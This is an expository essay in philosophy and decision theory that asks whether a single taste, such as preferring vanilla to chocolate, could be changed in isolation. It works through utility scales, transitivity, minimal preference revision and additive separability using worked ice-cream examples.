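# Changing a Single Preference Without Side Effects

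## The ice cream question and the terms it needs

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers one thing to another ranks the first above the second. Preferences change throughout life, usually along with much else about the person. A child who hates olives grows up, travels, eats with different people, and eventually orders them. An isolated change of preference would be more unusual, because it would leave everything else about the person as it was. Whether that could happen is partly a question for philosophy and decision theory (the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences relate to each other and to choice), and partly one for psychology.

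In the usual example, Ruth prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate. Someone offers her an intervention, perhaps a drug or an operation, that will make her prefer chocolate to vanilla and supposedly leave everything else the same, including her memories, beliefs, other tastes and friendships. The reversal is the target change, and any further difference the intervention makes is a side effect. An isolated change is a target change without side effects. These definitions need a standard for what counts as a further difference. Ruth will order differently in ice cream parlours afterwards, but hardly anyone would count that as a side effect, since ordering chocolate is a large part of preferring it.

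### Why a flavour

Ruth's preference looks arbitrary, in that she could as easily have had the opposite one. Little in her life depends on it, and it hurts nobody. She also seems to have no reason for it. If a friend asks why she prefers vanilla, she will say only that she likes it better.

*Accounting for Taste* (Food and Wine Aesthetics, 2024), an essay on aesthetic judgement, contrasts tastes such as preferring vanilla to chocolate with moral values, which concern whether people treat others justly or harmfully. The essay treats the ice cream preference as private without arguing for it. The contested question is whether preferring the reality show *Jersey Shore* to Proust is equally private.

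Philosophers call these preferences "matters of mere taste". Ruth may have no reason for preferring vanilla, but her preference still gives her a reason, other things equal, to order it. In *Pain for Objectivists*, Sobel (2005) examines what grounds such reasons. He finds fault with T. M. Scanlon's and Derek Parfit's accounts, which appeal to pleasure and pain, and concludes that nobody yet has a plausible rival to the view that desires ground these reasons. In later writing Sobel defends a "Modest Claim", that what people favour in matters of mere taste grounds some reasons, though not decisive ones, at least when they know accurately what the options are like. If desires ground Ruth's reasons, wanting chocolate more would by itself give her a reason to order it. If pleasure grounds them, she would gain that reason only if chocolate also came to taste better to her.

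Some writers argue that tastes in food can be criticized. Chen (2011), in *Matters of Taste Are Not “Mere Matters of Taste”*, describes subjectivism about flavour as the common view and argues against it. According to *Why I believe in objective tastiness*, a ripe peach is better than a mealy one, and a person who wants to eat a car, knowing that the meal will be painful, seems to be making some sort of culinary error. But these examples compare something good with something bad. Vanilla and chocolate are both good, so even someone who firmly believes in culinary error could allow that Ruth makes none by preferring either.

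The flavour preference is therefore a limiting case. If nobody could change even this preference alone, changing a moral conviction alone would look unlikely. Success with ice cream would be much weaker evidence that a moral conviction can be changed alone, because moral convictions usually have reasons behind them and consequences for other people.

### What a preference ranks

A preference compares two items, and theorists differ over what the items are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, economists commonly take them to be bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to be propositions, or things that might be true of the world. Goods are an awkward choice because whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a shelter.

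"Outcome" is the neutral word for whatever an agent ranks. An outcome can be a single feature, such as which flavour Ruth eats this afternoon, or a whole way the world could be, with the flavour as one detail.

Statements of preference between features leave a lot unspecified. Someone who says she prefers having a dog to having a cat has not said how she feels about having both. One way to make such statements exact is to compare pairs of possible worlds, one with vanilla ice cream and one with chocolate. For Ruth, vanilla is at least as good as chocolate if and only if she ranks the vanilla world at least as high as the chocolate world in every pair. The theorist still has to decide which pairs to include. A sensible selection would match the worlds in other respects and exclude those where somebody has poisoned the vanilla. Under this definition, Ruth's one preference about flavours corresponds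 to a vast number of rankings of worlds, so it counts as "a single preference" only at a chosen level of description.

Decision theorists represent an agent's ranking of outcomes with a utility function *u*, which assigns each outcome a number so that, for any outcomes A and B, *u*(A) ≤ *u*(B) exactly when the agent finds B at least as preferable as A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if the agent can compare any two outcomes. It is transitive if, when B is at least as good as A and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. If only the order matters, the numbers are close to arbitrary, so vanilla could get 2 and chocolate 1, or vanilla 900 and chocolate 3.

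Strength of preference takes more work, and the standard device, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is a gamble. Suppose Ruth ranks vanilla above chocolate and chocolate above no dessert. Set *u*(vanilla) = 1 and *u*(no dessert) = 0. Now offer her either chocolate for certain or a lottery that yields vanilla with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, and adjust *p* until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at *p* = 3/4, then

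*u*(chocolate) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The zero point and the unit are conventions. Multiplying every number by 4 and adding 1 gives new values (5 for vanilla, 4 for chocolate, 1 for no dessert) that represent the same preferences equally well. The relative sizes of the gaps do carry information, and the offer to Ruth is incomplete because "prefer chocolate to vanilla" specifies which number is larger but not by how much. After the procedure, she might barely favour chocolate, or she might prefer it so strongly that she would risk having no dessert for a good chance of it.

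In the modern theory, preferences come first and utility is only a numerical summary of them, not a measure of pleasure. Nineteenth-century economists used the word to mean something like pleasure.

Ruth's preference for vanilla is intrinsic if she holds it for its own sake, and instrumental if she holds it because of what eating vanilla leads to. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of a person who wants chocolate, so she wants to drive to the supermarket, so she wants her car keys in her pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the store, she no longer has a reason to want the keys. Instrumental preferences change when the beliefs behind them change. If Ruth avoids chocolate only because she thinks it gives her migraines, a doctor could reverse her preference in five minutes by showing her that it does not. That would be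 unremarkable, but the offer is interesting if her preference is intrinsic.

Ruth's preference for vanilla may not be intrinsic. She may eat vanilla for the pleasure of it, in which case she prefers pleasure for its own sake and vanilla as a means to it. An intervention that made chocolate the more pleasant flavour would then lead her to order chocolate instead, without changing her intrinsic preferences.

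### Pleasure, ranking and choice

Ordinary speech does not distinguish these things. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, identifies four senses of the word "prefer". His dog prefers ground beef to dry food, meaning that it enjoys the beef more. A politician who prefers one policy to another judges it better, either in some respect (a partial evaluation) or all relevant things considered (a total evaluation). A diner who tells the waiter that she would prefer the soup is choosing it. The fourth sense, favouring, covers things like admissions rules that give some applicants a better chance, and is not relevant to the ice cream question.

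Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. Most philosophers and decision theorists likewise treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices and is distinct from them, although some still defend the "revealed preference" view, which defines preference by choice. It helps to use "preference" only for the ranking and "liking" for the pleasure Ruth takes in a taste.

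The offer to Ruth could then mean any of three procedures. A surgeon might change her liking, so that chocolate tastes better to her than vanilla. She could still order vanilla because it reminds her of her grandfather, who used to make it. Or the surgeon might change her ranking, so that she judges chocolate better, all things considered, though both flavours taste as they always have. A cruder operation would change only her choice, and her hand would go to the chocolate while she wished it wouldn't.

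Psychologists already measure liking, wanting and choosing separately. *Association of Salty and Sweet Taste Recognition with Food Reward* describes the German version of the Leeds Food Preference Questionnaire, which shows people pictures of food. To measure liking, it includes the question "How pleasant would it be to taste some of this food now?" People also report how much they want the food now. In a third part, they pick between two pictures as fast as they can.

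According to *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016), the motivational pull of a reward (wanting) depends on large, robust brain systems that include dopamine pathways, whereas the pleasure (liking) depends on smaller, more fragile systems that do not need dopamine. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) divides wanting into this pull, which cues can trigger, and the considered desire for something a person thinks worth having. These two kinds of wanting normally work together but can diverge in addiction. Berridge also cites an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to feel anything, so their choices showed a kind of ranking without felt pleasure.

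Food gives a milder example. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) had 52 patients with major depression and 51 healthy volunteers rate how much they liked and wanted snacks, first from pictures and then with the food in front of them and in their mouths. At the picture stage, the patients wanted the snacks about 5 points less on a 100-point scale, but their liking ratings were almost identical to the volunteers'. The gap in wanting closed once the food arrived. The initial difference was small and only just reached statistical significance, and comparing two groups cannot show what altering wanting would do. However, cookies ranked highest and raisins lowest for both liking and wanting. So for most people choosing between most foods, liking and wanting agree, which is probably why people use one word for both.

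### Possible, achievable, acceptable

Someone who asks whether Ruth's preference could change on its own may be asking any of three questions, which are easy to confuse.

One question is whether an isolated change is logically possible, meaning whether there is a coherent description of a Ruth who differs from the present one in this preference and, by some stated standard, in nothing else. The answer depends on definitions and on how preferences fit together, and no experiment alone could settle it.

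Only experiments can show whether any real method achieves such a change. The Kavli Foundation's *No More Sweet Tooth* describes a study in which researchers switched off connections to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, in mice and left the taste cortex alone. The animals could still tell sweet from bitter but no longer preferred sugar. The result is impressive but far from Ruth's case, since it abolished a preference for sweetness in general and did not reverse a ranking of two sweet things.

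In an experiment reported by the British Psychological Society, researchers falsely told students that strawberry ice cream had once made them sick. These students then reported liking it less than they had a week earlier, while students who were not told the false story showed no such change. The same method failed with chocolate chip cookies. With ice cream, it worked by giving students a false belief about their past, which almost anyone would count as a side effect.

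Another question is whether Ruth would have reason to say yes. By her current preferences, a future of eating chocolate is slightly worse than a future of eating vanilla. Judged by how much pleasure it would give her, the chocolate future could be just as good, or better if her local shop keeps running out of vanilla. Philosophers who imagine pills that change people's desires usually choose more important desires, where the reasons for refusing are easier to see.

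The answers are almost independent of each other. An isolated change might be coherent even if surgery could never produce it, and Ruth might be right to refuse a reliable method if one existed. The only firm link is that no method can produce a change whose description is incoherent.

The stakes are higher with addiction and artificial agents than with ice cream. According to the incentive-sensitization theory, people with a drug addiction want the drug excessively but do not necessarily like it more. A patient who asks a doctor to remove the craving presumably hopes to keep her desire for her work and her friends, which may depend on some of the same motivational systems. Machines raise a similar problem. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, considers artificial agents that revise their values in response to new information, and notes that an agent that accepted illegitimate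 revisions would also be undesirable. An engineer who wants to correct one value in such an agent has to know whether its other values, including its willingness to accept legitimate corrections, will remain intact. A machine that could edit its own desires would need the same information about itself.

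## How changing one ranking changes others

Suppose Ruth ranks vanilla first, chocolate second and strawberry last. Her ranking contains three comparisons: vanilla over chocolate, chocolate over strawberry, and vanilla over strawberry. If a surgeon swaps vanilla and chocolate, only the comparison between those two changes, because strawberry stays below both. Swapping chocolate and strawberry instead would also change just one comparison.

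If Ruth ranks vanilla first, chocolate second and strawberry third, moving strawberry to the top changes two comparisons, because strawberry then beats both chocolate and vanilla. If a surgeon reversed only the comparison between strawberry and vanilla, Ruth would prefer vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to strawberry, and strawberry to vanilla, which violates transitivity.

The number of comparisons that must change depends on how many options lie between the two that trade places. Ruth used to rank each flavour in between below vanilla and above strawberry. Once she prefers strawberry to vanilla, she cannot keep both of those comparisons, so she must change at least one for every flavour in between. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, mentions a lunch menu with 23 items. A customer who ranked all of them and then came to prefer the worst to the best would have to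 change at least 22 of 253 comparisons.

The original offer to Ruth looks simple partly because vanilla and chocolate are next to each other in her ranking. If she ranked pistachio between them, making her prefer chocolate to vanilla would also change how she ranks pistachio against at least one of them.

### What is wrong with a circle

If the surgeon ignored transitivity, Ruth would be left with circular preferences. The best-known argument against such preferences is the money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Ramsey and illustrates with a stamp collector. Suppose Ruth starts with a vanilla cone. She pays 10 cents to exchange it for strawberry, which she now prefers, then 10 cents to exchange strawberry for chocolate, and 10 more to exchange chocolate for vanilla. She again has a vanilla cone but is 30 cents poorer, and the seller can start over. The argument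 assumes that each exchange is always worth some small payment to her, however much she has already paid. Even without a seller, Ruth would have trouble choosing from a freezer containing all three flavours, because she would prefer another flavour to whichever one she picked.

Donald Davidson made the stronger claim that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means. He compared preference with length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, it makes no sense to say that the third is longer than the first. On this view, the surgeon's plan does not describe a possible set of preferences.

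Real people may nevertheless have circular preferences. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the boxes are equally attractive in the other two colours. If such preferences are possible, a surgeon might be able to reverse Ruth's ranking of vanilla and strawberry without changing her other two comparisons. But Ruth would then be open to exploitation and unable to settle on a flavour, neither of which was true before. It would be odd to call that change isolated just because only one comparison had changed.

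Changing one preference without changing others is easier when a ranking has gaps. Grüne-Yanoff describes two agents who, to use flavours as an illustration, both prefer vanilla to chocolate and chocolate to strawberry. One also prefers vanilla to strawberry, while the other has never compared those two. Both come to prefer strawberry to chocolate, and later chocolate to vanilla. The agent with the gap can accept both reversals without changing anything else. The agent with the full ranking can accept the first, but it then ranks strawberry between vanilla and chocolate, so the second reversal requires another preference to change too. This result depends on replacing transitivity with a weaker rule, that preferences must not form a circle. Under full transitivity, the missing comparison would follow from the other two, so there would be no gap.

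### Errands and gambles

Swapping neighbours changes only one comparison among flavours, but Ruth also makes choices that depend on how strongly she prefers one flavour to another. Suppose her utilities are 10 for vanilla, 8 for chocolate and 0 for strawberry. Here are two ways to make her prefer chocolate:

- Edit A swaps the top two numbers, giving vanilla 8, chocolate 10 and strawberry 0.
- Edit B raises chocolate to 12 and leaves vanilla at 10 and strawberry at 0.

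Both produce the same order of flavours. Now suppose that Ruth has only strawberry at home, and that she can get her favourite flavour by walking to a shop in the rain. The walk costs her 11 units on the same scale. Before any edit, the errand would gain her 10 units, the difference between vanilla and strawberry, so she stays at home. After edit A her favourite is chocolate, but the gain is still 10 and she still stays at home. After edit B the gain is 12, and she goes out in the rain. (The calculation assumes that the cost of the walk simply subtracts from the value of the ice cream. Whether flavours and other goods combine so simply is a separate question.)

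Edit A does better with the errand, but it does not leave all her other choices alone. Offer Ruth either chocolate for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of vanilla and a 10% chance of strawberry. Before the edit, the gamble is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9,

which beats 8 for chocolate, so she gambles. After edit A, it is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, against 10 for chocolate, and she takes the chocolate. Edit B also reverses this choice, since the gamble is still worth 9 but chocolate is now worth 12.

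Ruth changes her mind about more than the 90% gamble. Before the edit, she prefers the gamble to chocolate whenever the chance of vanilla is above 80%. After either edit, she never does, so her preference changes for each of the infinitely many probabilities between 80% and 100%. A smaller edit would have the same effect, because even if she barely preferred chocolate to vanilla, she would like both possible outcomes of the gamble less than chocolate. The only way to preserve her old choice would be to raise strawberry above chocolate, which is a much bigger change.

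Ruth's choices about other gambles depend on which edit the surgeon uses. Suppose she can have vanilla for certain, or an 82% chance of chocolate and otherwise strawberry. Originally she takes the vanilla, because the gamble is worth only 6.56. After edit A she takes the gamble, because it is worth 8.2 and vanilla is worth 8. After edit B she takes the vanilla, because the gamble is worth 9.84 and vanilla is worth 10. Edit A therefore preserves only her choice about the errand, and edit B preserves only her choice about this gamble.

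The same thing happens with choices that nobody would describe as gambles. Grüne-Yanoff discusses a model by Richard Bradley in which an agent's tastes change but her beliefs do not. In Bradley's model, the new value of any prospect *X* is

*v\**(*X*) = *v*(*X*) + Σ [*v\**(*A*ᵢ) − *v*(*A*ᵢ)] × *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*),

where the *A*ᵢ are the outcomes whose values may have changed, *v* and *v\** are the values before and after, and *p*(*A*ᵢ | *X*) is the probability of each outcome given *X*. In other words, a prospect gains or loses value in proportion to how likely it is to lead to the outcomes that changed.

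Two hypothetical cafés each serve one flavour a day. The harbour café has chocolate on 60% of days, vanilla on 30% and strawberry on 10%. The station café has vanilla on 80% of days and strawberry on 20%. Ruth originally prefers the station café, by 8 to 7.8. Edit A adds 2 to chocolate and subtracts 2 from vanilla, which raises the harbour café by 0.6 to 8.4 and lowers the station café by 1.6 to 6.4. Ruth now prefers the harbour café, although nobody mentioned cafés when they made her the offer.

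### The trouble with counting numbers

Edit B alters one number and edit A alters two, but these counts depend partly on the theorist's choice of zero point and unit, which are conventions. Edit B is therefore not necessarily the smaller change.

After edit B, Ruth's utilities are 10 for vanilla, 12 for chocolate and 0 for strawberry. Multiplying them all by two-thirds gives 6⅔, 8 and 0, which represent the same preferences. The original utilities were 10, 8 and 0, so it now appears that chocolate stayed the same and vanilla fell. Raising chocolate to 12 and lowering vanilla to 6⅔ therefore result in the same preferences among the flavours.

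Edit A can also look like a change to one number. Multiplying its results by 1.25 returns vanilla to 10, keeps strawberry at 0 and puts chocolate at 12.5. With only three outcomes, any edit that keeps vanilla above strawberry can look like a change to chocolate alone. The theorist can always choose a scale on which vanilla is 10 and strawberry is 0, so only chocolate's number can differ.

The errand adds an outcome that isn't a flavour, the walk to the shop. Suppose the walk still lowers Ruth's total by 11. If chocolate rises to 12, she goes to the shop. If vanilla falls to 6⅔ instead, fetching chocolate gains her only 8, so she stays at home. The two changes differ because they give ice cream different values relative to getting wet. "Only one number changed" therefore has a clear meaning only after the theorist has said which outcomes keep their values. Fixing two is enough, since one can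 set the zero and the other the unit, but the answer depends on which two are fixed.

A sensible choice would be outcomes unrelated to ice cream. These make up most of what Ruth cares about, and the surgeon has promised to leave them alone. With that choice, edit B changes one number and edit A changes two. But only edit B sends her out in the rain, so the count is a poor guide to how much of her behaviour will change.

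### Theories of minimal revision

Logicians faced a similar problem with beliefs. When someone learns something that contradicts her beliefs, she has to give something up, and there are usually several ways to do it. In 1985 Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed axioms for revising beliefs without giving up more than necessary, and their approach became known as AGM, after their initials. Sven Ove Hansson adapted it to preferences in 1995.

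In Hansson's model, as Grüne-Yanoff presents it, a set of rankings represents the agent's state of mind, and she has a preference if every ranking in the set includes it. When she acquires a new preference, the revised state must include it, satisfy the rules of rational preference such as transitivity, and otherwise be as similar as possible to the old state. Similarity depends on how many comparisons appear in one ranking but not in the other. The model also lets the theorist mark some preferences as ones to change last. Alechina, Liu and Logan note in *Efficient minimal preference change* that Hansson also covers giving up a preference without adopting the opposite one, and adding or removing options.

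Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for an agent to change her preferences as little as possible. Revising preferences takes effort, and some of them, such as appetites and addictions, are very hard to shift. Old preferences can preserve the results of reasoning that the agent has since forgotten. Stable preferences also help make her the person she is, and let her plan ahead. These reasons are for a person revising her own preferences. A surgeon who changes Ruth's preferences from outside bears none of the effort, but the other two reasons still apply to Ruth.

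Grüne-Yanoff also allows a good reason to override the default of making the smallest change. Suppose someone prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one, and then comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants are very similar, say because both have a Pakistani chef, this person may have reason to move the Chinese restaurant above both.

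Haret and Wallner, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, give axioms for a method that starts with a complete ranking and always returns a complete ranking. In words, they are roughly as follows:

- The new ranking must include the new comparison. Everything else in it must come from the old ranking or follow from the old and new comparisons together.
- If the new information is itself circular, the old ranking stays as it was.
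- Only the content of the information matters, not how someone words it.
- If two pieces of new information are compatible in the right way, revising by both at once gives the same result as revising by one and then adding the other.

Haret and Wallner prove that a method satisfies these axioms exactly when it relies on an order of firmness among the agent's comparisons between adjacent options in their ranking. The method keeps the firmest comparisons it can.

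Suppose Ruth ranks vanilla, chocolate, strawberry and pistachio in that order, and now has to prefer strawberry to vanilla. The method starts with this new comparison and keeps all the old ones that cannot form a circle with it, which are those that put the other three flavours above pistachio. Two neighbouring comparisons remain, vanilla over chocolate and chocolate over strawberry, and she cannot keep both because they would form a circle with the new one. The method adds the one she holds more firmly and drops the other. If she holds chocolate over strawberry more firmly, the result is chocolate, strawberry, vanilla, pistachio. If she holds vanilla over chocolate more firmly, the result is strawberry, vanilla, chocolate, pistachio.

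If we know only the order in which Ruth ranks the flavours, we have no reason to prefer either result, because both change two comparisons. Her utilities give us more information than the ranking does. She prefers chocolate to strawberry by 8 units and vanilla to chocolate by only 2, so it seems natural to keep chocolate over strawberry and let vanilla fall.

Counting comparisons differently will not break the tie. In the three-flavour example, one result moves vanilla from the top to the bottom, and the other moves strawberry from the bottom to the top. These moves are the reverse of each other, so if the distance between two rankings is the same in both directions and does not depend on the names of the flavours, the two results must be equally far from the original. Haret and Wallner use this symmetry to show that a tie arises for every measure of distance that meets a few such conditions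 and agrees with the count of reversed comparisons about which rankings are further away. The two results agree only that strawberry beats vanilla, so a theorist who wants a single ranking needs something else to choose between them.

One way to choose between the solutions is by how firmly she holds each comparison. Another is to specify which option moves, which the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates with brands of mustard. "Raise strawberry above vanilla and leave the others in place" has one smallest solution, whereas "make her prefer strawberry to vanilla" has two. An earlier version of Haret and Wallner's theory, *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), also allows an agent to hold the disputed comparisons equally firmly, in which case she gives up both. This treats the two comparisons equally, but although she now prefers strawberry to vanilla, she no longer has a view about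 how chocolate compares with either.

With more options, the theorist also has to decide how to measure a change. Grüne-Yanoff compares three measures: how many comparisons reverse, how many options get a new utility, and how far the utilities move in total. Four possible results for Ruth's four flavours show that these measures can conflict. If the utilities are evenly spaced, their total movement is proportional to the total number of places the flavours move, shown in the last column.

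| New ranking | Comparisons reversed | Flavours with a new utility | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry, vanilla, chocolate, pistachio | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Chocolate, strawberry, vanilla, pistachio | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Strawberry, chocolate, vanilla, pistachio | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Chocolate, strawberry, pistachio, vanilla | 3 | 1 | 6 |

If we count the flavours whose utility changes, no change is smaller than dropping vanilla to the very bottom, but some are smaller by the other two measures. Swapping vanilla and strawberry is one of the smallest changes if we count places moved, though it reverses three comparisons.

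Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count reversed comparisons, on the grounds that these are what the agent has to give up. This count seems reasonable for a short list of flavours, but it ignores how strong the preferences are. Edits A and B each reverse one comparison, so they get the same count, even though only one of them makes Ruth go to the shop. Adding gambles to the list does not help, because each edit then reverses infinitely many comparisons.

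Changing several preferences is harder still. Alechina and colleagues give a fast method for removing a single preference while losing as few others as possible, but using it repeatedly can remove more preferences than necessary. Suppose Ruth is asked to drop her preference for vanilla over strawberry, and then her preference for vanilla over chocolate. To drop the first, she must also drop either vanilla over chocolate or chocolate over strawberry, because together they imply it. If she drops chocolate over strawberry, and then vanilla over chocolate as requested, she has lost three preferences. If she had considered both requests together, she could have dropped only the two she was asked to drop. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change for a set of preferences is NP-hard, which means that a method that was efficient in every case would also give efficient solutions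 to a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution.

### Are forced changes side effects?

A natural reply to much of this is that if Ruth cannot come to prefer strawberry to vanilla without another comparison changing, perhaps that change is part of what she agreed to. When a carpenter extends the shortest of three planks until it is the longest, it also becomes longer than the middle one, and nobody would call that a side effect. Davidson's view supports this reply. If transitivity is part of what it means to prefer something, Ruth could never have reversed vanilla and strawberry and left the other two comparisons alone.

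The reply seems right about some of the changes. A reasonable test is whether a change would happen under every edit that achieves the target. Suppose an edit makes Ruth prefer chocolate to vanilla, and strawberry stays below chocolate. She then has to choose chocolate for certain over a gamble with a 90% chance of vanilla and a 10% chance of strawberry. It would be strange to call this a side effect, because her new choice about the gamble hardly counts as a separate attitude from her preference for chocolate.

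The errand fails the test because Ruth goes out in the rain after edit B but not after edit A. The 82% chance of chocolate also fails, because she accepts it after edit A but refuses it after edit B. A surgeon who used either edit could not excuse these changes by saying that logic required them. They come from how strongly Ruth prefers chocolate after the operation, which the offer did not specify.

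Suppose Ruth ranks vanilla first, chocolate second and strawberry third, and the request is to make her prefer strawberry to vanilla. Chocolate must then change places with at least one of them, so a change in some other comparison is part of the target. The request doesn't specify which. Moving strawberry to the top puts it above chocolate, while moving vanilla to the bottom leaves chocolate first. Whoever changes her preference decides for her which other comparison changes.

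Even a change that does belong to the target may matter to Ruth. She might have agreed to prefer chocolate without realizing that she would stop going to the station café, where she knows the staff. That is a loss even if it counts as part of the target change, and a surgeon who wanted her informed consent would have to mention it. How much it should count against calling the change isolated depends on the standard used. Under any standard that takes errands and gambles into account, though, the surgeon must decide how strong the new preference should be, measured against something other than ice cream, and where to rank any flavour that used to lie between the two.

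## When a taste can be separated from everything else

The calculation weighing a walk in the rain against Ruth's favourite flavour was based on the assumption that she dislikes the walk equally whichever flavour she is fetching. That is plausible for rain, but a similar assumption is harder to make about pie, which many people like better with vanilla ice cream than with chocolate. If what Ruth wants with her ice cream depends on the flavour, changing her taste in flavours could also change what else she orders.

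### One preference, many comparisons

Ruth's preference for vanilla over chocolate covers many comparisons between whole situations. Ten yes-or-no details, such as whether there is pie or whether her brother is with her, are enough to give 1,024 comparisons. A conditional preference is her preference between the flavours when everything else is fixed at a stated level. For instance, if she ranks vanilla with pie above chocolate with pie, she prefers vanilla conditional on pie.

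People who state a general preference usually mean it "other things being equal", whether or not they say so. Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better for their living room than a square one. He was comparing tables of much the same height, wood and price, and did not mean that any round table would be better than any square one. *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) gives a general method for deriving such preferences from a ranking of more complete alternatives.

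The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made the idea a principle of his logic of preference in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) calls the principle amplification. Under it, someone prefers *p* to *q* if and only if, for any further fact *r*, she prefers *p* to *q* when *r* is true of both and when *r* is false of both. *Everything Else Being Equal* (van Benthem, Girard and Roy, 2008) gives the example of a person who prefers a raincoat to an umbrella, with boots or without. She may still prefer an umbrella and boots to a raincoat and no boots. The two preferences are consistent because the first only compares options that are the same with respect to boots.

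Von Wright's amplification is a strict test, under which Ruth prefers vanilla only if vanilla wins all 1,024 comparisons. A looser reading is "other things being normal", which van Benthem and colleagues illustrate with someone who prefers red wine to white except when eating fish. If eating fish counts as abnormal, this person prefers red on the looser reading. On the stricter reading they have no general preference, since white wins whenever both options include fish. The surgeon's offer to Ruth is ambiguous in the same way. An operation that made chocolate win in an ordinary bowl but not with pie would fulfil the offer only on the looser reading.

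The theorist also has to decide which other things to hold equal. Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman proposed sorting situations into classes whose members are alike in chosen respects, and comparing situations only within a class. Van Benthem and colleagues build on this by writing the list of respects into the logical formula. If the list is empty, any situation can be compared with any other. Adding to the list can only remove comparisons, and some additions remove all of them. If the colour of the ice cream has to stay the same, for example, ordinary vanilla and ordinary chocolate are never in the same class, so the list has to leave out whatever the flavour determines.

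### When the parts add up

Flavour is separable from the rest of the situation if Ruth's preferences between flavours don't depend on the rest. The rest is separable from flavour if her preferences about pie, company and so on don't depend on which flavour she is eating. Either can hold without the other. For example, only the first holds for someone who prefers vanilla whether or not there is pie, but wants pie only with vanilla.

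Both hold if Ruth's utility function has an additive form,

*U*(*f*, *r*) = *v*(*f*) + *w*(*r*),

where *f* is the flavour and *r* is everything else. Suppose she compares two versions of everything else, *r* and *r′*, while eating the same flavour. The difference in utility is

[*v*(*f*) + *w*(*r*)] − [*v*(*f*) + *w*(*r′*)] = *w*(*r*) − *w*(*r′*).

When two options have the same flavour, its value cancels out of the comparison, so a surgeon could change *v* in any way without altering how Ruth ranks them. If Ruth can also have any flavour with any version of the rest, she picks the best of each, so her choices about the rest stay the same too.

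The economist Gérard Debreu worked out when preferences have this additive form. His *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960, reprinted 2013) treats the question as one of three problems that it solves with the same geometric result. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa later brought Debreu's result into applied decision analysis. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) explains that preferences over three or more features have an additive form if and only if every group of features is separable from the remaining ones. The theorem also needs some technical assumptions. In the version in Bouyssou and Pirlot's *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, the main one is roughly that the features vary finely enough for a change in one to offset a change in another exactly.

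Preferences can lack an additive form even when each feature is separable on its own. Suppose a scoop of vanilla is worth $10 to Ruth and a scoop of chocolate $8, however many she has already had. The three features are the flavour, the number of scoops and the money she has left. She prefers vanilla for any number of scoops, more scoops in either flavour, and more money in every case. But if an extra scoop costs $9, she will buy it in vanilla and not in chocolate. Her trade-off between scoops and money depends on the flavour, so her preferences over the three features have no additive form. An operation that made her prefer chocolate by raising its value to her to $11 a scoop would also make her buy more scoops of it.

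Checking every group of features for separability would be tedious, but under suitable conditions a theorist can skip some of them. Gorman discusses this problem in *Conditions for Additive Separability* (1968). The best-known theorem of this kind is Gorman's, which concerns separable groups that overlap, such as a group containing flavour and pie and another containing pie and company. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples where the theorem fails because the groups are separable only in a looser sense.

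With two features, separability in both directions does not guarantee an additive form. Let (*a*, *x*) stand for level *a* of one feature combined with level *x* of the other. If Ruth's preferences are additive, and she is indifferent between (*a*, *x*) and (*b*, *y*) and between (*b*, *z*) and (*c*, *x*), then *v*(*a*) + *w*(*x*) = *v*(*b*) + *w*(*y*) and *v*(*b*) + *w*(*z*) = *v*(*c*) + *w*(*x*). Adding these equations and cancelling gives *v*(*a*) + *w*(*z*) = *v*(*c*) + *w*(*y*), so she must also be indifferent between (*a*, *z*) and (*c*, *y*). This requirement is called the Thomsen condition, and for two finely varying features it has to be assumed in addition to separability.

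If there are only a few options, even that may not be enough. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an abstract example with nine combinations, which works equally well as a dessert menu. From best to worst, Ruth ranks them as follows:

1. vanilla with pie
2. chocolate with pie
3. vanilla with a brownie
4. vanilla with a wafer
5. chocolate with a brownie
6. strawberry with pie
7. strawberry with a brownie
8. chocolate with a wafer
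9. strawberry with a wafer

A taste in flavours may not be separable even if it stays the same with every accompaniment. Suppose a woman prefers vanilla to chocolate and chocolate to strawberry with every accompaniment, and pie to a brownie and a brownie to a wafer with every flavour. She also ranks chocolate with pie above vanilla with a brownie, and strawberry with a brownie above chocolate with a wafer. If the values added up, these two comparisons would imply that she prefers strawberry with pie to vanilla with a wafer, but she prefers vanilla with a wafer. No numbers for the flavours and accompaniments can be added to reproduce her ranking, so there is no *v* for flavour that could be changed on its own.

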